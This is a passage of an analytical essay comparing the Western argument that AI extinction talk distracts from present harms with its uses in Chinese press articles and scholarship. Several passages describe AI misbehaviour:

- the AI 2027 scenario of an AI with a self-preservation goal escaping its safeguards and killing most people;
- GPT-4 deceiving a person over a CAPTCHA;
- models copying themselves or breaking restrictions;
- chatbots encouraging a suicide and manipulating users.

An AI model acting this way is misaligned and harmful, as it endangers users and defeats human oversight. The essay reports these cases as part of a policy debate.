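# Chinese use of the Western argument that AI extinction talk distracts from present harms

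## The Western argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is that talk of human extinction by artificial intelligence (AI) draws attention, money and regulation away from present harms, and that AI companies profit from the shift. Present harms are those that deployed AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, exploited labour and false information. The argument's best-known advocates are critical-AI researchers such as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Kate Crawford, who study AI in terms of power, labour and discrimination. Their opponents worry about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

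Chinese journalists, scholars and commentators make similar points. It is hard to tell whether they took these points from the Western critics or thought of them independently, because the argument is simple enough for two people to reach separately. To judge this, it helps to know what the Western critics said and which parts of their argument are distinctive enough to recognise in another language.

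### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. By early May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, so the people giving the warning were never all Western.

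The quarrel began with the letter's first footnote, which supports the statement that AI systems "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, along with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A stochastic parrot is a language model seen as a machine that mimics text statistically without understanding it, which is close to the opposite of a superintelligence.

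Within days, Gebru complained in a Twitter post that NDTV quoted that the people behind the letter cited her paper but "basically say the opposite of what we say". Bender called the letter a "hot mess" and wrote that the risks had never been about AI being "too powerful". According to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), she distrusted it partly because the institute subscribes to longtermism, an ethical view centred on humanity's very long-term survival. Mitchell also criticised the letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which reported that the Musk Foundation is a major donor to the institute. Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, complained that the signatories dwelt on speculative threats and proposed nothing against current ones, such as careless use that spreads misinformation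 or the unpaid use of artists' work.

The critics' "nothing" is too strong, since the signatories also asked for watermarking, auditing and liability when AI causes harm, and the first two dangers they raised were propaganda and lost jobs. But the critics had a point, because the letter doesn't mention discrimination or the people who label training data for low pay.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a much shorter statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented the single sentence, which put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both Turing Award winners, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and AI professors from Chinese universities. Leaders at Meta did not. The statement gave critics a clearer target than the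 letter calling for a pause that no company observed, because the heads of the firms building the most powerful systems had now signed a warning about them.

Bender responded with Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), in a Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which appeared in print as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". It opens by listing wrongful arrests, a growing surveillance dragnet, defamation and deepfake pornography, then discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through the software that manages workers. Hanna and Bender called the voluntary commitments that AI executives had made to President Biden that summer "toothless". They wrote that corporate laboratories produce pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to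 imaginary scenarios". They wanted policy to rest on research, including social science, into harms that people suffer now, and complained that too much published work on AI comes from companies or industry-funded academics.

### The argument in four steps

Critics rarely lay the argument out formally, but most versions come down to these claims:

1. Extinction by AI is speculative.
2. Attention, money and regulatory effort are limited.
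3. Extinction warnings draw them away from present harms.
4. The companies that issue the warnings gain from this.

The argument's claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers could in principle measure whether attention is limited and whether warnings about extinction divert it. Whether extinction is speculative is a forecasting question, so evidence bears on it, but nobody can check the answer in advance. The claim about who benefits is empirical where it concerns profits and laws, but much harder to test where it concerns motives.

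Hanna and Bender argue that extinction fears are speculative because language models produce fluent text without understanding or the ability to reason. They consider a machine that goes rogue a fantasy. In 2025, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, relied on a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. The institute also dismissed tests such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, as poor measures of what AI companies promise.

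This part of the case has weakened the most, because AI models have since improved greatly on such tests. High scores don't refute the complaint about proxies, but they make it hard to defend a flat denial that such systems can reason.

A more durable version of the argument doesn't depend on what models can do this year. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, point out that a probability of human-level AI is nothing like the probability of a coin landing heads. There are no past cases to count, so researchers poll experts for their personal judgments. The trouble is that when someone multiplies such an estimate by the number of people affected, even a 1 percent chance of an outcome that affects virtually infinite future generations outweighs any harm confined to the present, however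 certain that harm is.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the pause letter, sets out three reasons to take the risk seriously in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024). A machine could be vastly better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world. People could build one in the not-too-distant future. Unless they make sure that its goals match human values, it may pursue very different ones. Häggström says critics of extinction talk seldom explain which of these claims is false. If the danger is real, it makes sense to move attention toward it, so anyone who calls that a distraction has already taken a side on the risk itself.

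Häggström offers a simple model of limited attention, in which AI safety and AI ethics are neighbouring fields within a larger one. If the larger field receives a fixed amount of attention, any attention that safety gains must come at the expense of ethics. But alarm about safety might also increase the total by persuading people that AI's effects on society matter, and enough of the new attention might go to ethics to leave it better off. Häggström calls which of these happens an empirical question, and researchers have since run experiments and surveys on it.

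The critics' own evidence of diversion is mostly a sequence of events. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the wording of the extinction statement, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed for themselves. Some months afterwards, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits the argument but falls well short of showing that the warning caused her push, since companies had also been lobbying against the Act on ordinary commercial grounds, and a politician can add one worry without dropping another.

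The claim that AI companies gain from extinction warnings takes several forms, which critics do not always keep separate. The warnings may work as advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. They may attract investment. They may also steer lawmakers toward remote dangers, which cost nothing to regulate today, or persuade them that only the builders understand the technology well enough to control it. This last effect comes close to regulatory capture, in which firms shape regulation for their own benefit. A related claim, the open-source capture argument, is that large companies invoke catastrophe to obtain rules that burden open-source and smaller rivals. Any of these benefits could be real without anyone having planned it, and the warnings could still be true. Kayser-Bril half-jokingly suggests that chief executives met secretly in the spring of 2023, but concludes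 that they probably just noticed that the story worked.

Even if all four claims hold, the critics' conclusion also depends on a value judgment, which measuring attention cannot settle. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces part of the disagreement to moral priorities. People who work on existential risk tend to prioritize the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while critical-AI researchers put those who now carry the heaviest burdens first.

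### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These beliefs are popular in Silicon Valley and range from enhancing the human body with technology to settling outer space and giving moral weight to the far future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, traces the ideals behind much of the push for AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. On this account, the old attitudes survive among the people building AGI, who use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. The thesis explains why the same circles both warn about AI and build it, which the four steps leave unexplained. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan finds the label useful up to a point, granting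 that the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the optimistic investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders miss, such as that human minds are not special and that AI will do much to decide the future. But Brennan reads Torres as treating anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism or in settling space.

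Brennan also thinks that the philosophy matters less than Torres supposes. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whether or not they are longtermists. That seems right, and it limits how far the TESCREAL thesis supports the distraction argument. A movement's ugly origins may be a reason to examine its motives closely, but they can't show that the danger is imaginary or that anyone's attention has shifted away from present harms. The acronym is still valuable for tracing influence. It is too distinctive to be coined independently, so a Chinese author who uses it has almost certainly encountered Gebru and Torres's argument, directly or second-hand.

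### How critics put the case in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the criticism had widened from talk of extinction to talk of AGI in general. AI Now argued that constant talk of AGI's arrival, from boosters and doomsayers alike, reinforces an image of AI as supremely powerful, which keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse not to act. That image also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses should have a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents in whether a school scans their children's faces, but if AI is about to transform everything, those decisions seem to belong to engineers.

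AI Now says that existential-risk arguments feed the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools out of Chinese hands, and that this logic has influenced increasingly aggressive export controls. An American critic of Silicon Valley had therefore already connected extinction talk with measures against China. A Chinese writer could use that connection without mentioning the wrongful arrests and the wage theft.

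Müller and Spielkamp focus on money and staffing. They cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research, and say that its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. In job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2025, they found substantial resources going to speculative scenarios and fewer research posts on effects on society. The advertisements are weak evidence because they cover only two companies on one day. The money and the fellowship adequately show influence, but they would show diversion only if the same funds and the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms.

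In 2026 the claim that AI companies gain from extinction talk became more prominent. Kayser-Bril compares them with cigarette companies, which from 1953 defended themselves by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. AI executives do something stranger by advertising the danger of their own product, which even the nuclear industry never tried. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) makes a similar point about system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and failures. They look like the side-effect warnings that the law requires on medicines, but companies publish them voluntarily. The GPT-4 card contains an alarming story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold to the public, but it omits the human prompts and interventions that helped produce the story. Quanta concludes that no advertising budget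 could buy better publicity.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also argues that executives' talk of danger helps companies avoid regulation. It starts with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. This example is mixed evidence for the argument, because withholding a product is an expensive way to advertise it, but the publicity also promotes the company's other products.

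Bender's version of the argument had changed little in three years. In May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that the warnings direct attention elsewhere, "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation".

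### The reply that both risks can have attention

People who worry about extinction usually answer that nobody has to choose between addressing it and addressing present harms. The Center for AI Safety's press release, issued the same day as the statement, calls it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already feel. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks to tackle alongside the threat to human existence. Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. Audits and liability rules can serve either concern. Bristow and colleagues list a good deal of common ground, including support for many of the same policies and a shared belief that technology companies do not usually take responsibility seriously.

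Müller and Spielkamp reject most of this reply. They accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, and say that AlgorithmWatch itself takes long-term risks seriously. But they doubt the longtermist method, because a strict longtermist compares options by expected value over all future generations, and on that scale a present injustice can never count as much as a tiny change in the odds of extinction. A strict longtermist therefore could not consistently keep a promise to give both equal attention.

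The objection is a good one against strict longtermists. It is much weaker against the several hundred people who signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023, which makes no expected-value calculation and places AI beside pandemics rather than above everything else. Brennan adds that large effective-altruist funders divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that concern the future. The remaining question is whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns in practice.

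### Three grades of Chinese use, and the vocabulary

When the argument appears in a Chinese text, the wording may support a strong claim that it was borrowed from the West, or no such claim at all. The three grades below separate these cases, and an invented sentence illustrates each one.

In direct citation, a Chinese text names a Western critic or work and uses the argument to make a point of its own. For example, a text might say, "As Emily Bender has shown, the firms that warn of extinction are the firms with something to sell, so our regulators should start with the algorithms that set delivery riders' hours."

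In a relay, a Chinese text translates or reports a Western debate without adding a position. An example is the sentence "Several American researchers criticised the open letter as hype, while its signatories defended the call for a pause." A relay makes the argument available to Chinese readers, but it is not evidence that the journalist or anyone else in China agrees with it.

In a parallel argument, a writer reasons as the Western critics do without naming any of them. An example is "Silicon Valley's bosses tell doomsday stories so that nobody asks about the faces their cameras misread." This sentence alone doesn't show whether the writer got the idea from a critic such as Bender or simply distrusts large companies. Phrases such as "some foreign scholars believe" are harder to classify because they refer to a foreign source without identifying it. The phrase 随机鹦鹉 ("stochastic parrot") is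 also weak evidence of borrowing on its own, because people now use it for language models in general, whether or not they are making the argument it came from.

Existential risk is usually translated as 存在风险 (literally "existence risk") or 生存性风险 ("risk to survival"). Predictions that AI will destroy humanity are commonly called 末日论, the "doom narrative". That label is often dismissive, so a writer who uses it may be taking a side before giving any reasons. Regulatory capture is 监管俘获. 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese article on AI 安全 may be about runaway machines, leaked data, or state security.

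The containment reading, the view that Western talk of AI safety serves to hold back China's technological development, differs from the distraction argument. A text can assert it without mentioning present harms, and many of the critics in this dispute would not see it as their own view. The Chinese evidence comes from mainland authors and outlets. Hong Kong publications operate under different conditions and are often written for different readers, so they are labelled wherever they appear.

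## Western critics in the Chinese press, and which harms are kept

On 30 April 2026 Huanqiu, the website of the state-run Global Times, carried *AI末日论* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article from Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Its full title is a question about whether the doom narrative is a real risk or a "narrative trap" (叙事陷阱). The article names several Western sceptics, lists harms AI already causes, and reports a worry that extinction talk redirects resources. This makes it a good test of how much of the Western argument reaches readers of an official mainland newspaper.

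### A real risk or a narrative trap

Zhang opens with a scene from AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo helped to write. In 2035, an AI called Consensus-1 (共识一号) runs the world's governments and power grids. It developed from earlier versions of itself and acquired a goal of self-preservation that its safety mechanisms could not restrain. To make room for solar panels and robot factories, it releases biological weapons, kills almost everyone and keeps a few people as pets.

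Zhang says that some AI researchers do not regard such fears as groundless, and quotes a warning that Andrea Miotti, founder of the London nonprofit ControlAI, gave to the journal Nature. Zhang then puts the distraction argument as a question, asking whether people are facing a risk that is really approaching or whether a story about a future that hasn't happened has captured their attention. The rest of the article centers on that question.

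Zhang begins with a fair account of the case for worry. Existential risk (here 生存风险, a shorter form of the usual 生存性风险) depends on a machine's ability, not on whether it is conscious, a point Zhang takes from Katja Grace, co-founder of the research project AI Impacts. A system that outperformed people at most things would plan better, persuade better and act faster. The case also rests on conflicting goals. Developers may encourage one model to be honest, finish its tasks and improve itself, and when those aims conflict, the model may make a catastrophic choice for the sake of optimisation.

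Zhang adds two signs that the danger may be getting closer. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that some models were gradually gaining the ability to copy themselves under controlled conditions. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, says she has become rather nervous in recent months, though she was never a doomer.

The sceptics get about as much space. Gary Marcus, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at New York University, sees no particularly credible way for AI to cause human extinction. Casey Mock, who works on technology policy at Duke, points out that success in a controlled field such as programming doesn't show that AI can handle complicated real-world problems. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, says that AI has no concept of what is "real".

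Zhang also discusses the story that GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. Zhang explains that researchers' prompts had led the model to do this. Quanta's writers used the same story to show how a company's safety documents work as publicity, while Zhang takes it to show only that the model had no scheme of its own.

Zhang then turns to present harms, which he or she says are easy to overlook as the debate about future risks heats up. The list includes information manipulation, algorithmic bias, changes in employment caused by automation, and the use of AI in surveillance systems. Zhang argues that people can already observe these effects and urgently need to deal with them, whereas it remains highly uncertain whether machines will ever replace humanity entirely.

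Zhang's next step is weaker. He says that precisely for this reason, researchers who really understand AI are far less anxious than the media suggest, and that a University College London survey found only 3 percent of them worried about existential risk. Even if the survey is reliable, the urgency of present harms can't explain its result, because a researcher could think algorithmic bias urgent and also fear extinction.

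Zhang then returns to the worried side with Anthony Aguirre, whom he introduces as a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Aguirre thinks people shouldn't underestimate the risk if AI keeps improving and governance fails to keep up. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but Zhang doesn't tell readers that he is a leading campaigner. Luccioni, cited again, then makes the remark closest to the Western argument. She thinks portraying AI as a technology that decides humanity's fate may affect how outsiders judge the field and may to some extent change where resources and policy go.

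Zhang ends without taking a side. Zhang writes that AI's future depends on human choices, and that AI 2027 has another ending, in which countries invest more in regulation and safety research and the danger slows or changes course. The last sentence presents a choice between developing AI quickly and controlling its risks. The ending no longer mentions bias, jobs or surveillance, and the extra resources go to safety research, which is roughly the opposite of what Hanna and Bender want.

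### What Zhang took and what is missing

Zhang reports doubts that extinction is plausible and, in cautious terms, a worry that talk of it diverts resources. Zhang leaves out the claim that companies benefit from this talk, and doesn't mention valuations, lobbying, or the chief executives who signed the extinction statement. The article also doesn't discuss open-source AI, although Luccioni works for a company that exists to share models. It quotes no Chinese critics, and everyone in it works abroad.

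Without the claim about companies, the argument is no longer a criticism of Silicon Valley. Extinction talk becomes a mistake about priorities that nobody in particular profits from.

An English-speaking journalist may have left the money out before Zhang saw the story. Zhang credits Nature for Miotti's remark and gives no source for what the other six experts said, but it seems likely that their remarks also come from Nature's reporting. Only a comparison with the original could settle who made the omission.

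Nature's editors had already made this point in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, which benefits technology firms. A Chinese science reporter who follows Nature could easily have come across the claim about company interests, though there is no evidence that Zhang did.

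Zhang also uses Marcus narrowly, quoting him only on whether extinction is likely. A few months later, too late for Zhang to use, Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that AI already causes harm and that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies "has made the situation worse". Anyone who knew Marcus only from the April article would take him for a sceptic about what machines can do and would miss his complaint about the attention given to extinction.

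Most of Zhang's article relays other people's views. The passage on overlooked harms goes further, because Zhang attributes it to nobody and then quotes Luccioni in support a few paragraphs later, which is close to direct citation. But Zhang draws no conclusion from it, and the article never makes clear whether Zhang thinks the doom narrative is a trap.

### Company profit in the reports of September 2026

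Chinese reports from the following autumn do mention money. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted these reports. Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

On 9 September Huanqiu summarised an Axios report on the affair in *美研究员发出“末日警告”* (环球网, 2026). The article gives one sentence to critics who say that AI companies hype their products to raise their valuations and try to lure regulators into measures that would suit only the dominant firms. It then counters that Axios's reporters had been talking to company insiders for months and found them increasingly alarmed. Huanqiu names none of the critics and lists no present harms.

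Five days later, Phoenix Tech, the technology desk of the news portal ifeng.com, went further in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* ("AI companies keep warning of human doomsday, real worry or another way of showing off?") (凤凰网科技, 2026). The report relays a discussion among three editors at the American site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec suggested that a company that keeps disclosing how its models broke through restrictions may be advertising their power, perhaps unintentionally, since nobody fears losing control of a weak model. She thought that many researchers and executives were sincerely afraid, but that the doom narrative also suited the companies' commercial interests.

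Sean O'Kane partly disagreed. To him, incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's internal models on Hugging Face looked too messy to be publicity and suggested that some companies don't fully understand how their models behave. Anthony Ha agreed that this was the more alarming part of the story, but still made the distraction argument. He said talk of AGI, superintelligence and extinction can easily take up all the attention, so that people overlook lost jobs, data centres' energy use and its effects on the climate.

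Phoenix Tech therefore gave its readers both the claim about profit and the claim about attention, while Zhang did not give both. It also reported O'Kane's counter-evidence, which many Western versions of the argument leave out. But the report ends with a question for investors about how Anthropic's prospectus for its coming share sale will describe and price a risk to all of humanity. Nobody in the report asks what a regulator should do about data centres.

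Natasha Lennard (2026) published a sharper American version the same day, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She objected that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and "AI war machines" while executives get "incredibly rich". Both texts mention data centres, but only Lennard's mentions war and the executives' fortunes.

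The Chinese technology site ifanr focused on funding. Its article of 19 September, *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (爱范儿, 2026), retells a long post by Kevin Bass, an American blogger who had traced Anthropic's money. Bass alleges that the same circle of people helps create the alarm about AI and receives the budgets, powers and authority to judge that the alarm brings. Nearly six million people had viewed the post, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has long scoffed at the doom narrative, had shared it. The article is inconsistent about how far it endorses the allegation. In one place it says Bass has uncovered a huge conspiracy, and in another it says only that he tries to prove it.

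ifanr adds its own argument that people will lose their jobs whether or not the doom narrative is true. If it is true, AI will take everyone's job, from ordinary employees to chief executives. If it is marketing for a bubble, the jobs the bubble created will vanish when it bursts. ifanr therefore asks what the point of being anxious is. A critical-AI researcher would be unlikely to say this, because the purpose of the Western argument is to redirect anxiety toward problems that a government could fix.

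Neither Huanqiu nor Phoenix Tech mentions Gebru, Bender or Crawford. Their readers got the claim about profit from Axios and TechCrunch, and ifanr's readers got it from a blogger interested in finance. A Chinese commentator who repeats the claim in late 2026 may never have read a critical-AI researcher.

### Kate Crawford in translation

Crawford does appear by name in the Chinese press. On 13 April 2026 Fortune China published *人工智能* (Kamal Ahmed, 2026), a translation of a profile of her published in English a month earlier as *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*. Her appearance at the Mobile World Congress, a trade fair in Barcelona, prompted the profile. The city's design museum was showing *Calculating Empires*, a 24-metre mural on five centuries of technology and power that she made with the artist Vladan Joler.

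In the profile, she asks who has the power to set the rules that others must live by. When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) does damage, the designer, the company that deploys it, the business customer and the user can all plead ignorance, so she wants a chain of accountability that shows regulators who is responsible. She says agents that can read every deleted picture and unsent message will upend privacy. She asks her audience to imagine agents on a battlefield, and Ahmed adds that AI-assisted bombing has reportedly already taken place in Iran. She also recalls that people have used the idea of intelligence to sort populations by worth. The profile comes no closer than this to the history of eugenics in Gebru and Torres's account.

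The translation relays a critical-AI researcher's views, but she doesn't accuse anyone, in either language, of using talk of extinction to distract from present harms.

Fortune China's translation is faithful and keeps everything Crawford says about harm. The English is printed beneath the Chinese, so readers can check. The differences are small. When a British academic talks about decapitating "the regime's" ability to respond with missiles, the Chinese uses 对方, "the other side". The original headline mentions "one woman warning about the dangers ahead", while the Chinese headline contrasts achievement in one hand with killing in the other.

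Both versions of the profile leave out larger themes in Crawford's work. Reviewers she quotes on her website praise her book *Atlas of AI* for exposing "dehumanizing extractive practices" and a threat to a sustainable future on a global scale. The profile doesn't mention data workers or mines. Kamal Ahmed wrote it for business readers and left that material out before any Chinese editor saw the text. The only Chinese names in it are Huawei and Honor, which it describes, along with Google and Qualcomm, as sponsors of large pavilions full of remarkable new products.

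Western criticism could also reach Chinese readers through books. The Chinese University of Hong Kong Press edition of one book on predictive algorithms has a preface addressed to them, *中文版序*. Its author warns that people who feel uncertain about the future tend to hand decisions to AI, then behave as it predicted, and so lose some of their power to shape what happens. The author adds that AI predicts by extrapolating from the past, and that people forget this most easily when the predictions concern social behaviour or their own emotions. The warning is about present use, but the author blames human habits more than companies. Because the edition is in traditional characters and was published in Hong Kong, it shows little about what mainland readers see.

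Two Chinese-language searches, one on Crawford's book and one on Gebru (格布鲁), found no mainland text that takes up their argument. These searches are too few to show that none exists, and neither covered the Chinese names of Bender (本德) or Meredith Whittaker (惠特克), co-founder of the AI Now Institute.

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos in Brazil published a Portuguese translation of the reply by Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023). They wrote that AI's harms are real and present, and are caused by the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulation to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. A similar translation in mainland China would be much better evidence that the critics' own case had reached readers there than any number of articles on whether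 AI will kill everyone.

### An opinion piece in China Daily

*Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'* (Edesess, 2026) appeared on 5 January 2026 in China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper. The newspaper adds a note that the views are not necessarily its own, so the headline can't be taken as an official verdict on Western alarm. Michael Edesess is a mathematician and economist with an adjunct post at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He wrote in English, from Hong Kong, so the piece is little evidence of mainland opinion.

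He criticizes the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the podcast series *The Last Invention*. He goes through the stories that alarmed people. A chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself, and he did. Another convinced a man that he had made an earth-shattering invention. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

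Edesess thinks the chatbot in the Bing conversation was simply following patterns in its training text. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. That text included many romance novels, so when Roose asked about dark desires, the chatbot produced the sort of passage found in them. Edesess argues that it worked as designed and that it is wrong to say it went off the rails. He concludes that chatbot responses are predictable and not inherently dangerous, and that understanding this keeps attention on "realistic risks rather than exaggerated fears".

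Edesess's view of the technology is close to the stochastic parrot, although he mentions neither the phrase nor the researchers behind it. Bender and Gebru reason that if a system only imitates text, the people who built and deployed it must answer for what it does, whereas Edesess concludes that there is less to fear. He never names a realistic risk. He mentions the teenager's death, which would be central evidence for a critic of present harms, only as something from which doomers jump to the wrong conclusion.

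The reassurance doesn't follow either, because a product can work as designed and still hurt people. If a chatbot encourages suicide because those words were likely in context, that is a design defect and a reason to regulate it. Edesess's piece at most parallels the distraction argument, and only in claiming that extinction is far-fetched and that talk of it takes attention from realistic risks.

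### Which harms survive

The texts that come closest to the Western argument differ a good deal in which present harms they mention:

| Text | Present harms | Do companies gain from extinction talk? | Chinese example of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Science and Technology Daily | Information manipulation, algorithmic bias, changes in employment, surveillance | Not mentioned | None |
| Huanqiu, from Axios | None | Yes, as the view of unnamed critics | None |
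| Phoenix Tech, from TechCrunch | Jobs, energy use, climate | Yes, as an editor's view | None |
| Ahmed, Fortune China | War, unclear accountability, loss of privacy | Not mentioned | None |
| Edesess, China Daily (Hong Kong author) | A suicide and a delusion, as examples that doomers misread | Not mentioned | None |

Western critics usually specify who suffers. Hanna and Bender ask policymakers to study how delegating authority to automated systems disempowers the poor and intensifies the policing of Black and Indigenous families. When the extinction statement came out in May 2023, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* summarised the critics' concerns as algorithmic harm, resource use that worsens climate change, and exploited labour and stolen data, which both imply that someone is responsible.

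Zhang lists the same subjects without identifying who is harmed or who is responsible. "Algorithmic bias" leaves out the victims, and "the use of technology in surveillance systems" leaves open whether a police force, an employer or a shopping centre runs the cameras. The second phrase is broad enough to include state surveillance, but a reader in Beijing could as easily think of American agencies.

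The argument about labour changes even more. The Western critics write about workers whom companies already underpay, whether they label training data or take orders from management software. Zhang's article and Phoenix Tech's describe jobs changing or disappearing. That is also a present harm, but companies can lament it in their own press releases, and few will bring up wage theft. None of the texts in the table mentions data labelling, in China or abroad, or the algorithms that direct China's delivery riders.

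Race is the easiest omission to explain. Categories such as Black and Indigenous families belong to North American history, and a Chinese reporter writing for Chinese readers has little reason to keep them. But no one replaces them with a local equivalent, such as migrant workers or the elderly.

Political caution is one obvious explanation for the missing Chinese examples, particularly of surveillance. Another is that Zhang, Huanqiu and Phoenix Tech were all reporting on a foreign debate, and Fortune China was translating a foreign profile, so foreign examples came with the material. Chinese media can also report on how algorithms treat workers. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation, *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery riders, trapped in the system"), on how the delivery platforms' software kept shortening delivery times and pushed riders into breaking traffic rules. Chinese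 readers discussed it widely, and the platforms responded in public. A writer who wanted a domestic example for the distraction argument could have cited it.

### Trading accusations, and the Chinese rules

Asking whose harms a text leaves out risks starting an argument over which state's technological harms are "worse". Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak warn against such arguments in their introduction to AI Now's series of essays on China in technology debates. They write that these arguments usually end in "whataboutery" and distract from abuses that both Chinese and American actors should answer for. This is also a distraction argument, but the distraction is national rivalry rather than talk of extinction.

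They see two further problems. People in the United States argue against antitrust measures and accountability by presenting any check on American technology companies as a gift to China. And commentators who treat China as a monolith leave out the people there who resist. Whittaker and colleagues mention gig workers who speak out about gruelling conditions, and a thriving public debate on facial recognition in public spaces and housing complexes.

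The Chinese press texts largely avoid trading accusations, but they do so by leaving China out. None of them says that American harms are worse than Chinese ones, or that the US government should fix its own problems first. Chinese delivery riders and residents who object to face scans are as absent from these articles as from the American accounts that Whittaker and colleagues criticise.

China's government has acted on several present harms. Since 1 August 2021, a Supreme People's Court interpretation has required managers of housing complexes to offer another way in to residents who refuse a face scan. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021. Rules on recommendation algorithms, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, took effect on 1 March 2022. They require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations,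 forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits, and oblige platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay, hours and rest. Measures in force since 1 June 2025 bar companies from making a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity when another method would work, and ban facial recognition cameras in places such as hotel rooms and public toilets.

A critical-AI researcher would quickly notice the limits of these rules. They constrain companies far more than the police, since cameras in public places remain lawful for public security. The algorithm rules also tell platforms to promote "positive energy", an official phrase for content that the authorities like. But Chinese regulators did not need the distraction argument to take up present harms. The court's interpretation, the privacy law and the algorithm rules all came into force before OpenAI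 released ChatGPT in November 2022, at a time when hardly anyone outside a small circle was discussing extinction by AI.

A Chinese commentator could also use the record to turn the argument against Silicon Valley, by saying that Beijing regulated the apps that set riders' hours while American executives warned of extinction. Zhang, Huanqiu and Phoenix Tech could all have made this point, but none of them did.

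## Chinese scholars on who gains from extinction warnings

The most direct Chinese answer to who gains from talk of extinction comes from Dong Ting, an associate research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that governments and companies compete to define the dangers of AI because each gains when others accept its definition. China Daily published the article on 13 September 2025.

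### Risk as a field of competition

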